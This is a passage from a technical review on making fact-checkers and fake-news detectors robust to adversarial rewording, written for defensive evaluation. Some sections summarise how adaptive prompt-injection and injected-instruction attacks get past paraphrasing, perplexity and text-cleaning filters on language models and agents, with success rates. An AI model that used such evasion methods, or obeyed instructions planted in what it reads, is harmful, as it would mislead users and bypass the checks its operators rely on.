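| MANTIS | GossipCop | Framing | 77.7 → 78.6 | 75.4 → 78.5 |

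Neither SheepDog nor MANTIS lowered F1 on untouched articles. Apart from the expense of training, such a defence is worth having even if attacks are rare. But the PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so one changed verdict moves accuracy by 1.1 points, and the MANTIS gains on that set amount to about one or two articles.

The large LUN gain may not be typical. Wu, Guo and Hooi attribute it to detectors learning the habits of particular publishers, which fail when the test articles come from different ones. (They also describe the split as random, which would normally put the same publishers on both sides.)

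*MANTIS* also reports how often at least one of the three attacks changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. On GossipCop, training on the worst versions lowered that rate from 9.1% to 5.1%, a difference of roughly 50 articles.

### Where the gains came from

Almost all of SheepDog's gain comes from the rewrites. When Wu, Guo and Hooi removed them, F1 on attacked articles fell to 76.7, 71.0 and 53.3 on the three collections, close to the figures for plain RoBERTa. Removing another component, which trains the detector to name what is wrong with a fake article, lowered F1 by less than one point.

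That experiment removed the rewrites and the penalty for disagreement together, so it can't show whether the penalty helped. In a smaller test, the researchers added rewrites to the training data of Llama-2-13B without the penalty, and F1 on attacked articles rose by 7 to 8 points. AdSent and MANTIS don't use such a penalty either. An operator could start with rewrites alone and add the penalty only if it improves results on their own data.

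The choice of rewrites had a clearer effect. When MANTIS used a random one of the six versions, the combined attack rate on GossipCop was 9.0%, barely below the 9.1% without any rewrites. Training on the worst versions without the originals lowered F1 on untouched articles by 3 to 4 points compared with the full method, so the training data needs to include the originals.

*Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes AdStyle, which trains a fake-news detector on rewrites chosen to confuse it. In each of ten training rounds, a language model proposes 30 styles. AdStyle tries them on a few articles and keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. The results are given as AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random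 real one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the paper's version of the PolitiFact dataset, AdStyle raised AUC from 0.855 to 0.940 on articles rewritten in a publisher's style, and from 0.936 to 0.946 on untouched articles.

AdSent's gains are harder to attribute to rewritten training text, because much of the improvement probably came from ordinary training on news. The baseline Llama-3.1-8B in *MANTIS*, which was trained without rewrites, scored 93.0 on untouched PolitiFact articles, compared with 72.7 for the untrained model in the AdSent study.

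### Attacks written by a different model

A detector might learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote its training rewrites, and then fail when an attacker uses a different model. In the main tests of all three defences, the same model wrote the training and test rewrites, although SheepDog used different instructions for the two sets. Each study also includes a test with different models.

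- For SheepDog, Llama 2 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer of the training rewrites. F1 under attack was 80.8 on PolitiFact and 74.0 on GossipCop, almost unchanged, but fell from 85.6 to 81.9 on LUN.
- Tahmasebi and colleagues tested AdSent on SheepDog's four sets of GPT-3.5 rewrites of PolitiFact articles. It scored 84.4 to 87.7, compared with 79.9 to 82.4 for SheepDog.
- MANTIS scored 82.0 to 88.6 on those four sets, well below its 93.5 on untouched articles. *MANTIS* gives no result there for the same classifier trained without rewrites, so the benefit of the training is unknown.

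Park and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, in which AdStyle raised AUC from 0.831 to 0.912 against attacks written by Gemini-Pro. This gain was almost as large as the one against attacks written by GPT-3.5.

A classifier trained on one kind of rewrite may still fail on another. Tahmasebi and colleagues ran SheepDog on neutral rewrites of GossipCop articles, and it labeled 93% of the real ones fake. This is surprising because SheepDog's training includes neutral rewrites by GPT-3.5. The two sets of rewrites came from different models, which may explain the result, but so might an error in the reproduction of SheepDog.

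### Confidence scores under attack

An operator might avoid retraining by sending low-confidence verdicts to a person, but this depends on confidence falling when a rewrite misleads the model. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested whether it does in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, using SheepDog's articles and rewrites on three language models with no training for the task, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

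Their measure groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more verdicts. For Llama on LUN, the average gap rose from 1.6 points on untouched articles to about 34 points under attack, while accuracy fell from 87% to about 49%. On the most damaging of the four attack sets, accuracy was worse than a coin toss for every model and collection, ranging from 31% to 41%.

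Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many of the errors that rewriting causes. Lowering all the scores can't fully fix this, because with two possible answers the chosen one always has a probability of at least 50%, which is still too high for a model that is right a third of the time. Comparing confidence across several wordings of a claim might work better than reading a single score, but Singh and colleagues did not test that. They also didn't test detectors trained on rewrites, so it is unknown whether such training makes confidence reliable again.

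Sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all the drop in performance in this study, while neutral ones had little effect. This seems to conflict with the AdSent study, where neutral rewrites were the hardest for Llama-3.1-8B. The results differ partly because the two studies emphasise different errors. On GossipCop, neutral rewriting made the model miss 48% of the fake articles it had previously caught, compared with 10% to 13% for emotional rewriting. Emotional rewriting instead made the model reject 41% to 47% of the real articles it had previously accepted, compared with 13% for neutral rewriting. Neutral rewrites therefore matter more to an operator worried about falsehoods getting through.

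The studies still disagree on overall accuracy. Neutral rewriting lowered it by about 4 points on GossipCop in one study and raised it slightly in the other. Singh and colleagues used only rewrites by GPT-3.5, whose sensational style may be unusually uniform. They also ran no control task, such as sorting the same rewrites by topic, so the rewrites might have lowered the models' accuracy on any task.

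### Cost and fit for short claims

Training on rewrites adds no computation once the classifier is in use, whereas input transformation adds some for every claim. For example, AdSent, which rewrites each article first, took 14 GPU-hours to classify a set of Chinese news articles, while MANTIS took 0.17 GPU-hours on the same set.

Writing the training data could be cheap for short claims. Six rewrites for each of 10,000 claims would take 60,000 calls to a language model and cost about $126 at the GPT-4o prices quoted for simplification. Simplifying 60,000 incoming claims would cost the same. The operator also has to pay for checking the rewrites and training the classifier, and may have to repeat both when new kinds of attack appear or a new model replaces the classifier.

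Training also requires control of the classifier, so it isn't possible with a commercial service that returns only a verdict. An operator who can't train a language model but can write its instructions can include labelled examples with their rewrites. Wu, Guo and Hooi tried this with GPT-3.5, and F1 under attack changed by between −0.4 and +2.2 points compared with giving no examples.

The gains on news articles do not carry over directly to fact-checking systems. A detector with no evidence has to rely heavily on an article's style, so it has more to unlearn than a classifier that compares a claim with a passage. An article also repeats its main points over many sentences, while a short claim may depend on one number. Training the classifier also doesn't help when the search misses the evidence because the rewritten claim no longer names its subject.

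Of these tests, the one with texts closest in length to claims used short social media posts about COVID-19. AdStyle raised AUC under attack from 0.874 to 0.972 on these posts, but the classifier was again given no evidence. Aarnes and Setty tested short claims with evidence, but mostly measured whether the classifier detected a changed fact.

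## Testing against an attacker who adapts, and combining defences

Most results so far come from tests against attackers who did not know about the defence. Bethany and Chiang simplified rewrites that were already finished, and the fake-news detectors trained on rewritten articles were mostly tested on the kinds of attack they had trained on. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or can query the defended system, can keep rewording a claim until it gets past both the simplifier and the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

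### What happened to published defences

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of manipulated images and evaded all of them. One detector, a classifier trained to give manipulated images a separate label, caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack method at the defended classifier, every attempt succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration.

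Another of the ten worked much like a consistency check. It ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. The detector caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed for it, but a revised attack got past it 98% of the time. If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, the detector would have looked moderately robust.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. One of the thirteen defences protected speech recognition by transcribing the start of a recording separately and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript. The new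 attack fooled both the recogniser and the check every time, and needed to alter the sound only slightly more than an attack on the undefended system.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend that researchers treat a test as a sanity check if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They also warn that if an adaptive attack does no better than one made without knowledge of the defence, the researchers have probably adapted it badly.

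These attackers could make tiny numerical changes, guided by the classifier's internals. Someone rewording a claim often sees only the verdict and has to keep the falsehood intact. The success rates therefore don't carry over to rewritten claims, though the lesson about testing against an attacker who adapts still applies.

### Adaptive tests on text

No published study appears to have attacked a fact-checking system that was already using a claim simplifier. Sultana and colleagues paraphrased only attacks that had already been generated. The closest adaptive tests are of paraphrasing and filtering in other settings.

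*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) studies attacks on agents, which are language models that act on a user's behalf. The attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. When paraphrasing was used to defend an agent built on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, but this rose to 54% when the attacker adapted to the paraphrasing. Adapting to a perplexity filter raised the success rate from 22–24% to 61–76%.

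*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence in evidence search, including searches on FEVER. The attacker planted a document, and the defender paraphrased each query five ways. The planted document still appeared in the top five results more than 90% of the time on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several paraphrases at once did as well as with no defence. The attacker controls a document rather than the claim, so this is only indirect evidence about adversarial rewrites.

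A defence can look much stronger when the attack used to test it was developed without the defence in place. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to get harmful answers from Llama-3-8B behind a perplexity filter. Their attack succeeded 88% of the time when they developed it against the complete defended system, but 8% of the time when they developed it against the bare model and then tried it on the defended system.

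Bethany and Chiang measured simplification in the second way. The gap for claims may be much smaller than in the Chen experiment, because the attacker there knew everything about the defence and could try tens of thousands of strings per request, compared with ten queries per claim. But the size of the gap can't be worked out from the published reduction of 40% to 65%.

### A study with held-back attacks

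In the November 2026 preprint *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P tested several defences against kinds of attack that had not been used to build any of them. The study covers attacks on a small decision model using injected text and altered characters, not claim rewriting, and all of its data are synthetic. I describe it at length because its method would suit a claim simplifier.

The model, Laya, reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options, such as "positive" or "neutral". An attacker who controls part of the text tries to make Laya choose a particular wrong option, or just to stop it from choosing the right one. Khan and P applied 81 scripted edits to 566 short texts, which a language model had written along with their correct labels. For most sentence attacks, they count a success only when a correct answer changes to the option the attacker wants.

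Khan and P split the attacks into kinds that defences could draw on and kinds that were held back. Defences could draw on four kinds: instructions that name an option, bare option names placed in the text, character noise, and neutral padding. The held-back kinds included new wordings of the instructions, text imitating model output, claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer, and other character tricks. Khan and P wrote one text-cleaning filter using only the first four kinds, and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code before producing any results on the others. They also wrote a broader filter with the full list of attacks in mind.

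The table gives attack success on a version of Laya that they had trained further on 2,818 examples.

| Attack | No filter | Frozen filter | Broader filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence attacks the frozen filter was written from | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Unseen sentence attacks | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Unseen character tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Padding, neutral or naming an option | 21.6% | 21.4% | 26.6% |

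The frozen filter cut the sentence attacks it was written from by 72% in relative terms, and unseen ones by 27%. Testing it only on familiar attacks would have greatly overstated its value. The broader filter did better on unseen attacks, which shows how much its author's knowledge of the test can improve the results.

On the 566 texts, the frozen filter did not reduce performance on unattacked input. This is easier to achieve with a filter that deletes only suspicious phrases and odd characters than with a simplifier, which rewrites every claim it receives.

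#### Many tries

The figures in the table are averages over fixed strings. Khan and P also calculated how often at least one of several unseen strings would work on the same text. In the next table, "attack-trained" means the model's training data included the four permitted kinds of attack.

| Model and defence | 1 string | 5 strings | 10 strings | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, trained further | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
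| The same model with the frozen filter | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Attack-trained Laya | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |
| Attack-trained Laya with the broader filter | 2.8% | 9.5% | 14.7% | 34.6% |

The frozen filter reduced attack success by 22% in relative terms when the attacker had one string, but by only 3% when the attacker could choose from 34. If ten strings each had an independent 18% chance of working, at least one would work on 86% of texts. The measured figure was 60%, which is lower because most of the strings failed on some texts.

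The attacker only had to pick strings from a list, with no learning involved. An attacker who improved each string after seeing the last answer might do better.

#### Training and consistency checks

Khan and P compared Laya trained on attacks with a control trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks. Attack training cut the success rate of unseen sentence attacks from 33% to 3%. The rate for unseen character edits and neutral padding combined fell only from 25% to 20%, and the rate for character edits alone fell from 35% to about 32%. Clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower than the control's, with an interval ranging from a 4.6-point loss to a 0.5-point gain.

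Training on one kind of sentence attack worked almost as well against another kind, probably because all of these attacks add a sentence that names an option. Adversarial rewrites have less in common, so training on hedged claims, for example, may do little to protect against claims with a missing name.

The best consistency check deleted the option names from the text and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Khan and P used AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the AdStyle tests, to score how well the check distinguished successfully attacked texts from unaltered ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The check scored 0.95 on unseen sentence attacks but 0.46 on unseen character edits and padding. Using low confidence as the warning sign scored 0.84 on the character edits and padding but only 0.69 on the sentence attacks.

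The researchers set the threshold for each of four checks so that it flagged 5% of unaltered texts on familiar tasks. The same thresholds flagged 8% to 18% of unaltered texts with an unfamiliar set of options and in other languages. The name-deletion check had the lowest rate. Nobody tested whether an attacker who knew about these checks could avoid them.

Khan and P acknowledge that they wrote every attack themselves, with few examples of most kinds, and ran each kind of attack training only once. The exact rates therefore matter less than the differences between familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and between one try and many.

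### A test plan for a claim simplifier

An operator could adapt this method to a simplifier in six steps.

1. **Write down what would count as failure.** Before the test, the operator sets the largest acceptable clean cost and the highest acceptable attack success rate. Khan and P recorded 16 predictions, all but one before any experiment, and six of them failed. They had expected edits to the options' descriptions to be more damaging than injected sentences, for example, and those edits had almost no effect.
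2. **Freeze the simplifier.** The model version, instructions, temperature and fallback rules all have to stay fixed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. If the operator changes the instructions after seeing the results, the simplifier needs a new test.
3. **Hold back whole kinds of rewrite.** The developers might work with added hedges and long sentences, while the test also includes vague wording, persuasive framing and rewrites by people. Holding back claims but using the same kind of rewrite would be much less informative. Somebody other than the developers should write the held-back set.
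4. **Let the attacker query the defended system.** The attacker should know that a simplifier is running and see whatever a real user sees, which may be only the verdict. The undefended system should face the same attacker with the same number of queries. Finished rewrites from earlier attacks can serve as a sanity check.
5. **Report success against the number of queries.** A claim counts as beaten after *n* queries if any of the first *n* rewrites changed a correct verdict and kept the falsehood. The operator can plot this for both systems at one, two, five and ten queries, and beyond ten if the service allows more.
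6. **Measure the clean cost on the same claims.** The untouched versions go through both systems several times, alongside the other controls for a fair test, such as neutral paraphrases.

Repeating part of the test with fixed evidence, as Cen and colleagues do, would also keep failed searches from affecting the result. If the simplifier helps only when the system runs its own search, most of its benefit probably comes from finding better evidence.

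Such a test is affordable. Bethany and colleagues report that their attack costs $0.30 to $0.50 and takes 45 to 90 seconds per claim. Attacking 500 claims with and without a simplifier, three times each, would cost about $900 to $1,500. The simplifier's calls would add roughly $30 at the GPT-4o prices quoted earlier. The six runs through the claims would take about 38 to 75 hours in total if claims were attacked one at a time.

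If the system judges 400 of the 500 claims correctly before the attack, an attack success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a simplifier that halves attack success from one that barely helps, but not to rank two similar simplifiers.

### What two checks catch together

Bethany and colleagues leave combined defences, such as simplification with consistency checking, to future work. Without measurements of these combinations on claims, an operator has to start with calculated estimates.

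Suppose each of two checks catches 60% of adversarial rewrites and flags 5% of honest claims. If they are independent, and the system flags a claim when either check does,

- share of rewrites caught = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%
- share of honest claims flagged = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

If 2% of 10,000 claims are rewrites, the first check catches 120 of the 200 and raises 490 false alarms. Adding the second check catches 48 more rewrites but also raises about 466 more false alarms, so only 9% of the extra flags are correct, compared with 20% of the first check's flags. Flagging a claim only when both checks agree would reduce the share of rewrites caught to 36% and the share of honest claims flagged to 0.25%.

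The 84% is probably too high, because some rewrites are hard for any check to catch. Suppose each check catches 90% of the easier half of the rewrites and 30% of the harder half, which is still 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easier half and 51% of the harder half, or 75% in total. An attacker who learns to produce only the harder kind reduces that to 51%.

Checks on claims are especially likely to fail together, because the same language model may write both the simplified version and the paraphrases, and every version may lead to the same search results.

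An operator can measure the overlap on a sample of rewrites:

share caught by either = share caught by the first + share caught by the second − share caught by both

If each check catches 60% and both catch the same 50%, together they catch only 70%.

Earlier attempts to combine defences show both problems. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that accepted an image only if it passed a series of checks. Its designers had reported that the first check caught 80% of attacks without false alarms. Against a stronger attack, the first check caught 62% and also flagged 37% of untouched images of handwritten digits. The full series flagged 92% of those untouched images. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak" after they attacked the average output of three classifiers and reduced the accuracy of the classifiers' majority vote to 1.5%.

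The Antares-Smaug results are more encouraging. When the attacker could choose from 34 strings, the broader filter cut attack success by 38% on the ordinary model and by 40% on the attack-trained one. The filter helped about as much whether or not the model had trained on attacks, as we would expect if the two defences acted independently. They work very differently, since one edits the text and the other changes the classifier. But the filter's designers knew the list of attacks, and the combination still let through more than a third of them.

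### An order for the layers

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that many defences of Google's Gemini models did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to those attacks. They argue for defences at every level of a system, since nobody can list all possible attacks in advance. For a fact-checking system, it makes sense to begin with the measures that use the fewest resources and do the least harm to honest claims.

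| Layer | What it adds | Extra cost per claim | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Fewer tries for an attacker | Almost none | None for most users |
| Character cleaning | Removes invisible and look-alike characters | Almost none | Negligible |
| Classifier trained on rewrites | Steadier verdicts across wordings | None after training | None |
| Second search, with a simplified claim | Evidence that the original wording missed | One short model call and one search | One model call |
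| Second verdict, on the simplified claim | A warning if the verdicts differ | One verdict | Little, if both run at once |
| Review of flagged claims | Corrects some of the errors | A costlier system or a person's time, for flagged claims only | Seconds to days, for flagged claims only |

Query limits come first because every other defence weakens as the attacker gets more tries. Stopping the attack in the Bethany study after four queries would have limited its success rate on ICL to roughly 18–23%, instead of 30%. On attack-trained Laya, a limit of five strings instead of 34 would have cut the success rate from 58% to 15%.

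An attacker can easily get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. The operator can also count similar claims across all accounts, but many honest users will submit near-copies of a popular rumour, and vague rewrites may not look similar enough to count. Limits also don't stop an attacker who practises on another system. The rewrites in the Ou experiments damaged three systems that the attacker had never queried. Khan and P found that the attacks that worked best on the public version of Laya also tended to work best on their own version.

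Character cleaning should come before any step that reads the text, since an invisible character can disrupt the simplifier as well as the classifier. It has to preserve accents and other scripts, or it will damage legitimate claims in other languages.

The simplifier comes later because it is more likely to change what a claim means. Keeping the original claim, and using the simplified version only for a second search and verdict, limits that harm. It also limits the delay if the two versions are processed in parallel. Suppose simplifying takes one second, and a search and a verdict take two seconds each. The original system takes four seconds. Adding the simplified version takes the total to five seconds if the original claim is processed without waiting for the simplifier, or nine if the two versions are processed one after the other.

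Each layer needs its own break-even calculation, because later layers have fewer attacks left to catch. A first layer that lowers accuracy on clean claims by 1 point and raises it on attacked claims by 14 is worth using once about 7% of claims are rewrites. If a second layer also lowers clean accuracy by 1 point but raises accuracy on attacked claims by only 3, its threshold is 25%. The operator can measure these gains by switching off one layer at a time and letting the attacker adapt again to the remaining layers. Replaying rewrites developed against the full system would understate the missing layer's value, because those rewrites had already got past it.
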